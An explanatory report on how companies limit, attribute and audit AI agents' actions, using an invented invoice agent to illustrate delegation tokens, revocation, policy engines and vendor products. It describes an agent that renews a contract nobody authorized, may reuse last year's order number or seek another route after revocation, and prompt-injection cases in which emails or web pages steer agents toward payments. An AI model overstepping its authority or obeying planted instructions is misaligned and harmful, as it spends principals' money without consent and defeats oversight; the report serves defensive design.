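# Agent security platforms: how companies limit, attribute and check what AI agents do in their systems

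## What an agent security platform does

An agent security platform is software that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions in a company's systems as the agent attempts them, and records who or what acted. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in other software, such as reading mail, looking up a record or paying a bill. Companies have long had controls for employees and for ordinary programs, but neither set suits agents well.

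OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoice. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices anything odd, and either proceeds or asks someone. The software applies fixed rules to the same fields and stops when the input falls outside them. The agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing. Companies pay for agents because they can adapt, but this ability is also where the security problems start.

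Suppose the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the service, so the agent pays to renew it. The payment goes through because the vendor is approved, the amount is under the limit, and the payment system accepts the agent's credentials, even though nobody at the company authorized the contract. An employee would have recognized the renewal as a new commitment and asked first, and conventional software would have stopped because it has no rule for renewals.

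What an agent can do in a company's systems is separate from what it is allowed to do. The first depends on which systems accept the agent's credentials and which operations those systems offer, and the second on what someone with the authority to decide has permitted. A company can leave some gap between the two for employees, because most people don't assume that having access to something means they may do whatever they like with it. For an agent, the company has to write down which of the possible actions are not allowed and add controls to block them.

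### The clerk and the invoice agent

In an invented example, a company's accounts clerk pays its vendors, and the company gives her an invoice agent to handle the routine cases. The agent works with three systems: the accounts mailbox, which receives messages from vendors and can receive them from anyone else who learns the address; a vendor database with names, prices and bank account numbers; and a payment tool that sends bank transfers. The company limits what the agent can do in these systems.

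| | Mailbox | Vendor database | Payment tool | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Read and send | Read and change | Pay up to $20,000 | Renew, with her manager's signature |
| Invoice agent | Read, and draft replies for the clerk | Read only | Pay up to $5,000 per invoice and $25,000 per day, to the account on record, against an approved purchase order | None |

Anything beyond the agent's limits goes to the clerk. The daily total limits what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before somebody else has to decide. With only a cap of $5,000 per invoice, an agent could pay forty invoices in an hour and spend up to $200,000. The guide also warns against counting only actions that change something. Requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't stop the agent from reading a confidential record to write it.

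The model only produces text. A harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment, turns some of that text into action. When the model produces a structured request, such as one to pay a vendor a certain sum, the harness passes it to the payment tool and returns the result. This request is a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts both reading and writing as tool calls, so the agent also makes a tool call when it looks something up in the vendor database.

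Many tool calls travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents find and call tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions rather than look things up. This convenience also makes it harder to set limits on agents. OpenAI points out that an update may add a write operation to a connector that could previously only read. The agent can then do more, even though nobody at the company has changed anything.

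Authentication and authorization are often confused in everyday speech. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to something. A principal is the entity that receives authorizations and is therefore "the unit of accountability". The clerk and the company are both principals. Agent security platforms treat the invoice agent as a principal too, so that the company can limit and record the agent's authority separately from the clerk's. In the renewal story, authentication worked and the payment tool correctly identified the agent calling it, but the company had no check on whether this agent had authority to take on a contract as part of this task.

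People in the trade call almost any such check a guardrail, whether it is enforced or advisory. An enforced guardrail can stop an action, while an advisory one can only influence the agent or warn somebody. For example, a payment tool that rejects transfers above $5,000 is an enforced guardrail, but an instruction forbidding the agent to sign contracts is advisory, however strongly worded. OpenAI advises companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent effects that must not happen automatically. Surapani and colleagues grant that training can make models propose unauthorized actions less often, which leaves fewer for later checks to catch. But they don't count a prompt or a trained disposition as enforcement, because neither guarantees that the model will comply.

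### Older ideas about protection

Most of the principles behind these platforms predate language models by decades. Saltzer and Schroeder set out least privilege: every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The principle is useful even when nobody intends harm, because it limits the damage from accidents and reduces the number of programs an auditor must examine when something goes wrong. Under this principle, the invoice agent may read bank account numbers but not change them. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, because the company can't list in advance every step the agent will need, and developers are tempted to give it a broad set of tools at the start. In the invoice example, the company settles for limiting the payee, account and amount in each call.

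The same paper calls for complete mediation, which means checking authority for every access to every object. Suppose the company puts a check in front of the payment tool, but the agent also has a web browser in which the clerk is still logged in to the bank. The agent could then make a payment through the browser without passing the check. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the clerk removes a vendor from the list at noon, the system must not rely that afternoon on a permission it worked out at nine.

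Three years earlier, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report for the United States Air Force, had proposed a reference monitor to do the checking. The panel wanted to protect shared computers from users who have legitimate access and mean harm. The monitor compares each attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a matrix, with those who act down the side and the things they act on along the top. The company's limits above have the same form. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

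Anderson found that GCOS III, a commercial operating system, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while working on a user's behalf. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor didn't help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse in full, and testers had already broken through its protections several times. A language model can't meet these requirements either. Nobody can test it completely, and text in an incoming email can alter its behaviour, which is a kind of tampering. Whatever checks the invoice agent's payments therefore has to be a fairly small program outside the model. Anderson also assumed that the system always identified every user correctly, which is much harder to ensure when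 agents work on other people's behalf.

A monitor can meet all three requirements and still allow an action it should block. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

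Hardy asked what the programmers should have done differently and found no good answer within that design. The compiler code was correct when they wrote it and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and the firm that licensed it, and had no way to keep them separate. This made it a confused deputy, a program that somebody tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks it. The invoice agent is vulnerable to the same problem because it has the company's authority to pay and receives requests from anyone who writes to the mailbox.

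Prompt injection exploits this position. An attacker puts text into material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request to forward data or start a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The finance agent holds valid credentials, so the payment goes out. The bank's system authenticated its caller correctly but could not detect that a stranger's email had prompted the call.

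The paper therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorization, and not only as a weakness of models. This seems right for a company's purposes, because a model may be tricked at some point, and this approach focuses on what actions a tricked model can complete. The agent's case is still harder to deal with than Hardy's, because an agent receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of language, whereas Hardy's compiler received a file name in a slot meant for file names. An agent may also choose a different next step when run again.

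### One payment through the platform

Following one call shows how the parts of a platform apply these principles. Before any call, the company enters the invoice agent in an inventory, with its accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. An agent that an employee set up on a laptop without telling anyone has no such entry. If it uses a shared key, the systems it calls may identify only the key, leaving nobody able to tell afterwards whose agent it was.

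A paper supplier sends an invoice for $2,400. The agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, and produces a tool call with the vendor's number, the amount, the account and the order number. The harness sends the call to an enforcement point, where the platform intercepts an action and applies a decision to it. This company's enforcement point is a gateway in front of the payment tool, but a platform can intercept calls in several other places.

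The gateway first checks the agent's identity by verifying the call's credential, ideally a short-lived token that ties the agent to the task and to the clerk who started it. The gateway then passes the facts of the call to the policy engine, which evaluates the company's policies. A policy is an executable rule that allows the action, denies it or sends it for approval. Here the vendor is on the list, the account matches the database, the order exists, and the sum is within both limits. The engine returns "allow", the gateway forwards the call, and the bank transfer goes out.

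The policy engine's decision takes effect only if the gateway enforces it. If a call can reach the payment tool without passing through the gateway, even a well-written policy won't stop it, so the platform again needs complete mediation, which means that every call is checked.

Finally, the platform writes a log entry. OpenAI asks companies to record at least the person or system that started the work, the agent and its task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result. The result needs its own field because a blocked payment and a completed one both leave a record of the same request, and an investigator has to be able to tell them apart.

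The subscription renewal goes through the same parts. It costs $1,200, the vendor is on the list and the account is correct. But no purchase order covers another year, so the engine returns "send for approval", and the clerk gets a notice that should describe the twelve-month contract as well as the payment. The order number arrives in the agent's own call, and an agent trying to finish its task might supply last year's. Surapani and colleagues warn of decisions that rest on facts "produced by the very model it governs". The policy engine therefore has to look up the order in the purchasing system and confirm that it is still open and covers this purchase.

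The platform can block some malicious instructions in emails but not others. If an email contains instructions to pay the paper supplier at a new account number, the platform stops the payment because the number doesn't match the database, even if the model follows the instructions. If the email instead contains instructions to include a rival vendor's prices in a draft reply, no payment rule applies, and the agent is allowed to read those prices and write drafts. The only remaining protection is the clerk, who may not notice the prices before she sends the reply.

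### Who supplies the parts

Few companies build all this themselves. The Agent Security Index, an online directory that calls itself vendor-neutral, listed 102 tools in six categories on 20 November 2026. The categories only roughly match the parts of a platform.

| Kind of product | Tools listed | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and authorization | 16 | Identities, credentials and permissions |
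| MCP gateways and scanners | 17 | An enforcement point in front of tools; scans of the tools for flaws |
| Agent runtime security and posture | 23 | Inventory, monitoring, enforcement of policy |
| Prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails | 17 | Filters on what enters and leaves the model |
| Agent audit and observability | 13 | The log |
| Red teaming and evaluation | 16 | Attacks on the company's own agents, to find weaknesses |

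The directory checks its listings against the vendors' own websites and marks its laboratory tests as pending, so it is a fair guide to what is on sale but doesn't show whether the products work. It also shows that a "guardrail" can be just a text filter, which may catch the malicious email but does not check whether $1,200 for a renewal is within the agent's task.

Large vendors bundle several security functions into one product. Microsoft's Agent 365 combines a registry of agents with identities and access policies, and covers agents from Microsoft's and other firms' platforms. IT-Administrator's *Agent 365*, a trade-press report on its general release, gave the price as $15 per user per month. It listed network controls as available, discovery of unregistered agents as a preview, and run-time blocking of suspicious agents as still to come. Buyers of a suite may therefore be able to inventory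 their agents well before all of its enforcement features are available.

The same caution applies to the largest number in circulation, Microsoft's (2026) claim that organizations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between its launch in May and 17 November. Press reports such as Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) repeat the company's figure without independent confirmation. The figure counts registrations, which can take very little effort because once a customer connects an outside platform, Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into the registry with no change to their code. Microsoft's announcement doesn't separate agents that run daily from those that somebody tried once, or agents that can move money from those that only answer questions.

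## Agent identity and delegated authority

The gateway in front of the payment tool could check a credential that tied the invoice agent to its task and to the clerk. Many agents have no credential that precise. They access a company's systems under one of four arrangements, which differ in what the receiving system can determine about a call.

The easiest option is to let the agent use the clerk's credentials, by giving it her password or a browser where she is logged in. The payment tool then treats every call as hers and applies her $20,000 limit instead of the agent's $5,000. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that every later log will also show the agent's actions as the person's own. They work for a vendor of agent controls, but this claim doesn't depend on their product.

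A company can instead use a service account, which is a login for programs. If the invoice agent shares one with a payroll export and a reporting script, the payment tool can identify the caller as a finance program but can't determine which one. The account must also have permissions for all three programs, so the agent gets access it doesn't need.

If the agent has its own identity, the payment tool can apply the agent's limits and block it without locking anyone else out. But the tool still can't determine whether the clerk or her manager asked for the work. In the fourth arrangement, the agent keeps its own identity, and each call also includes the identity of the person the agent is acting for.

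| Arrangement | Whom the payment tool can identify | What it can't tell | Who loses access if the company blocks the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credentials | The clerk | Whether she or the agent acted | The clerk and the agent |
| Shared service account | The account | Which program acted, and for whom | Every program on the account |
| Own identity | The agent | Who asked for the work | The agent |
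| Own identity, acting for a named person | The agent and the clerk | Whether the clerk wanted this payment | The agent, or the agent only when it works for her |

An identity is only useful if the agent can prove it. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) reject fixed API keys as proof of identity because anyone who copies one can use it. They want the company's infrastructure to give each running agent a short-lived credential bound to a cryptographic key. Oswal and Cadeddu issue their credentials based on facts the agent can't choose, such as where it runs. They warn against accepting a name that the agent merely writes into its request, since the agent could then pick its own identity.

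Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to any credentials, because an injected instruction could make it disclose them. The harness or a separate service therefore has to attach the credential after the model produces the tool call.

### Acting as the clerk or acting for her

The fourth arrangement needs a single credential that identifies two parties. The usual method builds on OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may use your calendar. In OAuth, an authorization server issues a token, and the app presents it to the service it needs to use. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another.

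The program sends the server a subject token, which represents the person who needs something done, in this case the clerk. It may add an actor token, which represents whoever will do it. If it sends only a subject token, the result is impersonation, and the receiving system can't distinguish the agent from the clerk. When it sends both, the server can issue a token for delegation, which gives the agent part of the clerk's authority and keeps both identifiable. The clerk's token can include a "may_act" entry that names the agent as allowed to act for her, and the server can check this entry before issuing the new token.

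Impersonation in this sense is safer than a borrowed password, because the server can limit the token to certain operations, a few minutes or a single use. The payment tool still cannot detect that an agent was involved.

A delegation token for the invoice agent might look like this, with invented addresses:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
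  "exp": 1796116200,
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

Each entry is a claim. The first three give the server that issued the token, the system that should accept it, and the time the token expires, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 9:10 a.m. UTC on 1 December 2026). The "scope" claim lists the permitted operations. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the person whose authority the agent uses, and "act" identifies the party now acting. Without the "act" claim, this would be an impersonation token.

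Now suppose the invoice agent calls a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of its work. This one is a vendor checker that looks up the paper supplier's bank account. The invoice agent calls it with a token that covers only vendor lookups, and the checker exchanges that token for one that the vendor database accepts:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://vendors.company.example",
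  "exp": 1796115900,
  "scope": "vendors.read",
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "vendor-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the vendor checker, which is acting now, and the inner one identifies the invoice agent, which acted before it. The clerk remains the subject. Each further step would add a level, with the earliest actor deepest.

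Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (Jones et al.), the vendor database may base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are listed for information only, so the database can't refuse a request because of one of them. If authority is to shrink along the chain, the authorization server has to write the reduction into each new token.

The notation isn't settled either. Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent in a different claim, "client_id", and the user in "sub". *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing specifications don't represent actors consistently across token types. A company that buys from several vendors should check that all its systems read the agent's identity from the same claim. Otherwise, one log may identify the agent while another identifies only the clerk.

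### Narrowing authority at each step

The invoice agent can take only some of the actions open to the clerk, and the vendor checker can only read vendor records, which the agent can also do. Surapani and colleagues describe well-formed delegation as "monotonically attenuating", meaning that authority may shrink or stay the same at each step but never grow. A sub-agent's token should also expire no later than the invoice agent's, because otherwise it would extend the agent's authority past its expiry.

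Token exchange lets a program request a smaller scope and lets the server grant it, but doesn't require either. The standard leaves the rules to whoever runs the server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, lists among the open problems that agents can create sub-agents that create more sub-agents, with no clear mechanism for reducing scope with each new level.

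If the invoice agent skips the exchange and hands the vendor checker its own payment token, the checker can make payments. If the checker also reads vendors' websites, instructions planted on one of those pages can lead to a bank transfer. Without the token, they could at most have produced a wrong answer. The payment tool's log will name the invoice agent as the actor, because the token identifies that agent. Kasselman and colleagues call it an anti-pattern for tools to forward the tokens they receive, since this makes theft easier and lets an attacker move from one system to the next.

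The server might instead issue a proper new token that names both agents in the "act" claim but keeps the old scope. The log would then record the delegation chain correctly, but the checker could still make payments. An accurate log of the chain therefore doesn't show that anyone reduced the permissions passed along it.

An agent can also request more authority than it needs by asking for access to several systems at once. The invoice agent needs to read the vendor database and write drafts in the mailbox. If it requests one token for both systems with the scopes "read" and "write", Jones and colleagues interpret this as a request for every scope at every system, including write access to the vendors' bank account numbers. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

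Access can be narrowed further inside the payment tool, which may consist of several smaller programs. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it for a payment of a different amount. They recommend exchanging the access token on arrival for a transaction token, which covers a single transaction with fixed details. A thief who obtains the transaction token for the $2,400 payment to the paper supplier can't use it to send $4,900 or make another payment.

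### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI ties these credentials to tasks. When the clerk asks the agent to handle the morning's invoices, the platform creates a task token, bound to her and to the running agent, that reflects the permitted purpose and scope. The harness exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a specific system and action. This lets the company refuse before the agent contacts the payment tool.

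It also leaves several credentials that may outlast the task. A company has to stop the program that chooses the agent's actions and also revoke the agent's authority, so that other systems refuse its credentials. Revoking authority is harder because the payment tool can check many tokens without contacting the server that issued them. It accepts such a token if the signature is valid and the token hasn't expired.

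Suppose the clerk starts the task at 9:00. At 9:05 the agent queues three payments of $4,000 each, with a payment token that expires at 9:35, and a worker program starts processing the queue. At 9:10, before the first payment, the clerk learns that the goods never arrived and presses stop. The harness shuts down the agent and the server cancels the task token. At 9:12 the worker presents the payment token. The token is still valid, so the payment tool accepts it, and $12,000 leaves the account over the next few minutes.

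A token obtained through exchange can remain valid after the original token is revoked, even when every component works correctly. Jones and colleagues define an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. An implementation may pass a revocation on to the new token, but this isn't a general feature of the protocol.

Shorter token lifetimes help. If the payment token had lasted 60 seconds, as in one of the standard's examples, the worker would have needed a new one by 9:12, and the server could have refused to issue it. A short lifetime doesn't help if the worker also holds a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens without going back to the user. Jones and colleagues don't expect servers to issue refresh tokens in a typical exchange, but allow them for work that continues while the user is away, as much agent work does.

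Oswal and Cadeddu instead check a kill switch at every authorization, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action. This delays every action, and because their system refuses whatever it can't check, an outage of the checking service also blocks legitimate payments. Kasselman and colleagues recommend sending revocation notices to the affected systems, which must then stop using their stored tokens and decisions. Notices add less delay to each call, but a payment can go through before one arrives. A check at every action seems worth the delay for bank transfers, which are hard to reverse, but a token that lasts a few minutes is probably enough for looking up a vendor's address.

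Revoking an agent's authority without stopping the agent is also incomplete, because the agent keeps running with everything it has already read and may look for another way to finish its task. OpenAI therefore asks companies to stop issuing credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to other systems. They should also verify that any work the agent had already delegated is contained, which in this case means checking the queue.

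### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra is Microsoft's service for managing who and what may sign in to a company's systems. *Announcing Microsoft Entra Agent ID* (Simons, 2025) introduced a version for agents in May 2025, primarily as a way for companies to see which agents they have. Microsoft has since added conditional access, a set of rules that grant or deny an agent access based on its context and risk. The rules cover agents that assist a user, agents that run autonomously and agents with their own user accounts.

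A directory like this works best for agents that somebody registers, not for those that employees set up on their own laptops. Abdo (2026) presented Microsoft's response on 19 October 2026 in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, Microsoft is extending Entra Agent ID to local agents and to previously unknown agents that its security sensors discover. It is also adding detection for 35 more types of local agent, which brings the total to 60, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The new identities are separate from those of the people who use or sponsor the agents, so a company can apply policies to an agent that nobody had connected to Microsoft's products.

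Part of this was still a plan in October. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* says Microsoft intends to provide identities for discovered agents. Even once those are available, registering an agent won't by itself change the credentials it uses. If a coding agent on the clerk's laptop signs in to the vendor database with her password, the database will still identify it as her, even if the directory lists the agent. The company will know the agent exists but will still have to move it off her login.

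Microsoft announced a related feature, Dynamic Permissions, in which an agent starts with no standing permissions and can never gain authority its user lacks. This is the first step of the narrowing chain, from *A₀* to *A₁*, and it assumes the agent has a user.

### No requester, several requesters, and a sponsor who has left

When a scheduler starts the invoice agent at two in the morning, nobody has delegated authority to it, so an accurate token has the agent itself as the subject and no "act" claim. Kasselman and colleagues provide for this case by letting an agent obtain a token in its own right. The responsible person is better recorded in the inventory as the agent's owner, because an owner answers for the agent in general, while a requester asks for a particular piece of work. If the company puts the clerk in the subject field instead, perhaps because the payment tool requires a person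 there, its records will falsely show that she requested the payments. Since there is no user whose authority would limit the agent's, the company has to set the agent's limits entirely by policy.

An email from a vendor could also start the run, but the vendor has no authority over the company's money to delegate to the agent. If the platform treated the vendor as the requester, the agent would become a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

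Permissions are harder to set for an agent that several people share. The invoice agent might sit in a chat channel with the clerk, her manager and a warehouse supervisor. The manager is allowed to sign contracts, and the supervisor isn't allowed to see bank details. If the agent holds everyone's permissions, the supervisor can get it to do things only the manager is allowed to do. If it holds only the permissions all three have in common, it can't see the bank details it needs to pay anyone. South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve a group, and notes that the designers of OAuth had individual users in mind.

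The best available approach is probably to issue a separate token for each request, with the requester as the subject. This works for actions, but it doesn't stop the agent from looking up an account number for the clerk and repeating it to the supervisor ten minutes later, because the number is already in the model's context and tokens don't control how the model uses it. Separate tokens also don't suit joint decisions. If the clerk requests a renewal and the manager has to agree, the token has only one subject field for two people, and the "act" claim is meant for a succession of actors rather than two people deciding together.

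Finally, suppose the clerk sponsored the agent, meaning the directory listed her as responsible for it, and she leaves the company. The effect of closing her account depends on how the agent gets its access. An agent that used her password stops working, and people notice. An agent on a shared service account keeps working. So does an agent with its own identity, but nobody is responsible for it any more. An agent that acts for her by name should fail at its next token exchange if the server checks whether she still works there, but tokens it already holds may remain valid until they expire.

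Companies should reassign or suspend such agents when the sponsor leaves, but few will manage to do this by hand for thousands of agents. Microsoft documents an automated clean-up that runs after someone deletes an agent's identity, but someone must first decide to delete it. Gerke reported in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* (November 2026) that automatic management of the whole life cycle, from setting up an identity to removing it, was available only as a public preview. Microsoft put "who owns each agent" first among the questions raised by its 50 million registrations.

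### Whether agents need anything new

Some identity specialists think the industry exaggerates how new the problem of agent identity is. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, whose author also co-wrote the IETF draft, argues that proposals for agent identity keep reinventing token formats and credential life cycles that already work at very large scale. It says companies have enough standards but have "an assembly gap". An agent is a workload, the industry's term for a running program, and systems for identifying workloads already exist. Kasselman similarly argued at a June meeting that AI is software and that nobody is starting from scratch, according to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

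The draft by Kasselman and colleagues follows this approach. It explains how to combine existing protocols and defines no new ones. Its six authors come from companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud division. In August OpenAI still described it as an individual draft. By 9 September 2026 the IETF's record showed that the working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the document. It isn't yet a standard and may change after a vendor claims to comply with it.

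The objection is right about identity. Nothing in the invoice example needs a new kind of token, and a company that waits for one before taking away its agents' borrowed passwords is making a mistake. But a workload identity identifies the program, not the task. This hardly matters for a payroll program, because its code determines what it will do. The invoice agent, however, is the same workload on the same server with the same credential whether it is paying the paper supplier or trying to renew the document-signing subscription. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore call workload identity "necessary and not sufficient" for a caller that decides its own actions.

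Existing standards can carry information about the task, as transaction tokens do, but somebody has to supply it. Kasselman and colleagues assume that an agent receives a mission, usually in ordinary language, and that a planning step turns it into a list of required permissions before the agent asks for a token. Their draft does not cover that step. Someone therefore has to work out which actions "handle this morning's invoices" permits before an authorization server can issue a correct, narrow and short-lived token for it.

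## Permissions and written policies

A company needs a way to write permissions down before it can turn "handle this morning's invoices" into a list of permitted actions. Access-control systems mainly grant permissions by role, attribute, relationship or capability. Each method can express some of the invoice agent's limits but not others.

| Basis | A grant to the invoice agent | What the grant can't express |
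|---|---|---|
| Role | Agents in the role "accounts payable" may use the payment tool | The amount, the vendor, the task |
| Attribute | The agent may pay approved vendors up to $5,000 | Anything the company keeps no record of |
| Relationship | The agent may pay vendors assigned to the clerk it is working for | The purpose and size of a payment |
| Capability | The holder of this token may pay the paper supplier $2,400, once, before 9:10 | Whether somebody was right to issue it |

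Roles work fairly well for employees, because a job title predicts most of the access a person needs, but they are too coarse for the invoice agent. Renewing the document-signing subscription was a payment, so a role that permits payments would have permitted it. A company can create narrower roles, but covering every combination of three payment limits, four departments and two classes of vendor already takes twenty-four roles.

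Attributes are facts about the agent, the thing it acts on, the action and the circumstances. A policy can use them to enforce the $5,000 limit and require an open purchase order. But its decisions depend on those facts being correct. If a junior employee can mark a vendor as approved in the database, that employee can in effect authorize payments to it.

Relationship rules are easier to maintain because when the company assigns a vendor to another clerk, the permission changes too. However, the paper supplier and the document-signing service are assigned to the same clerk, so these rules can't distinguish the invoice she wants paid from the contract she never agreed to.

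*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a capability as an unforgeable object that carries one specific permission. Authority comes from the object, not from the identity of whoever holds it. Capabilities would have protected Hardy's billing file, because the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the file he named, and he had none for the billing records. But someone still has to decide which capabilities to issue. If the issuing service accepts an attacker's invoice as genuine, it will issue a valid capability to pay it.

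In practice, a company combines roles, attributes, relationships and capabilities. For example, a role can determine which agents can access a payment tool, attributes and relationships can limit each payment, and a capability can carry the resulting decision to the tool.

### Where four limits overlap

Even a well-written grant to the agent is only one of the limits that apply to a call. Let *U* be the set of tool calls that the requesting user may make, *G* the set that the company grants the agent, *T* the set that the task needs, and *C* the set that company-wide rules leave open to any agent. The agent's effective authority *E* is the set of calls that belong to all four:

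*E* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T* ∩ *C*

In the table below, the company has added a ceiling that stops all agents from paying into an account whose number changed in the past week, because fraudsters often send a fake notice of new bank details before an invoice.

| Call | User's rights (*U*) | Agent's grant (*G*) | Task's scope (*T*) | Company's ceiling (*C*) | In *E*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the paper supplier $2,400, for the clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
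| Pay a $7,000 invoice, for the clerk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the record of a vendor with no invoice this morning, for the clerk | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Look up a vendor's bank account, at the warehouse supervisor's request | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay $4,000 to an account number changed yesterday, for the clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each rejected call fails in a different column, so skipping any one set would let one of those calls through. A platform that checked only the agent's grant would allow three of the four calls.

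The overlap can also be too small for legitimate work. Limiting Hardy's compiler to each user's rights would have protected the billing file, but presumably it would also have stopped the compiler from keeping its usage statistics. The invoice agent has the same problem if the supervisor isn't allowed to see payments but asks whether the company has paid a vendor. The company could give the agent a separate tool that looks up the payment under its own authority and returns only "paid" or "not paid".

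### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

Microsoft announced a commercial version of this idea, called Dynamic Permissions, on 19 October 2026. According to Help Net Security, it gives an agent only the authority an approved task needs, only for as long as needed, and within the limits of the user's rights and the organization's policies. The agent's permissions can shrink or expire as the task changes, while the user keeps their normal access.

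Microsoft's documentation for agent identities describes a limit on the permissions an agent can receive. An agent may request permission to read one user's mailbox, and the user or an administrator can consent. But Microsoft blocks privileges that involve administrative control or extend across a tenant, which is one customer's whole Microsoft environment.

A related feature changes an agent's limits according to its estimated risk. In Help Net Security's example, an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its work. The system can then remove its permission to approve expenses but let it continue to review them, and isolate or stop it if the risk rises further. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, the company can contain the agent without locking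 out the employee. If the risk estimate is too high, the system blocks useful work. If it's too low, the agent keeps its ordinary permissions, so those have to be tight enough to limit the damage on their own.

Microsoft had earlier argued that OAuth 2, the standard behind the tokens described above, needs an update because agents require much more granular and dynamic permissions. For example, the invoice agent's sample token has the scope "payments.create", with no amount or recipient. A more detailed token could specify these limits, but a person or program would still have to work out the right permissions from the clerk's request. Help Net Security's report includes no measurements of how well Microsoft's product does that.

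### A policy as a function

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, describe a harness for agents that run on a user's own computer. They define a policy decision as a function with four inputs and three possible outputs:

*D*(tool, arguments, state, rules) → allow, ask or deny

The arguments are the details in the tool call, such as the vendor and the amount. The state is everything else the decision depends on. For the invoice agent, it includes the vendor's record, the purchase order and the total paid so far today. "Ask" sends the call to a person. The function does not take the model's reasons for making the call as an input, so an email that leads the model to treat a payment as urgent does not change the answer unless it also changes the call or the state.

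A rule in Agentao has conditions on the tool's name, the arguments and the state, and an outcome that applies when all three conditions hold. The order of evaluation matters because a broad permission could otherwise override a narrow prohibition. Agentao first rejects actions that are never safe, then anything that isn't a read if the agent is in read-only mode, and then anything prohibited for the current run. It then checks the host application's rules and the presets for the agent's mode, and follows the first one that applies.

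Agentao rejects malformed calls and unknown tools. If no rule applies to a call, it asks the user when the tool's own settings require confirmation, and otherwise allows the call. This default may be convenient for a coding assistant on a laptop, but it seems too permissive for an agent that pays bills. If somebody registers a new tool and forgets to require confirmation, the agent can use it straight away. The invoice company should instead deny every call that no rule allows. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety for their system.

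### Rules for the invoice agent

The company's limits now fit into eleven lines. The engine reads them from the top, and the first rule that applies decides.

```text
 1  pay            DENY    if the vendor is not on the approved list
 2  pay            DENY    if the account is not the vendor's account on record
 3  pay            DENY    if that account number changed in the last 7 days
 4  pay            ASK     if no open purchase order covers the payment
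 5  pay            ASK     if paid on this invoice + this amount > $5,000
 6  pay            ASK     if paid today + this amount > $25,000
 7  pay            ALLOW
 8  read vendor    ALLOW   if the vendor has an invoice in this task
 9  read mailbox   ALLOW
10  draft reply    ALLOW
11  any tool       DENY
```

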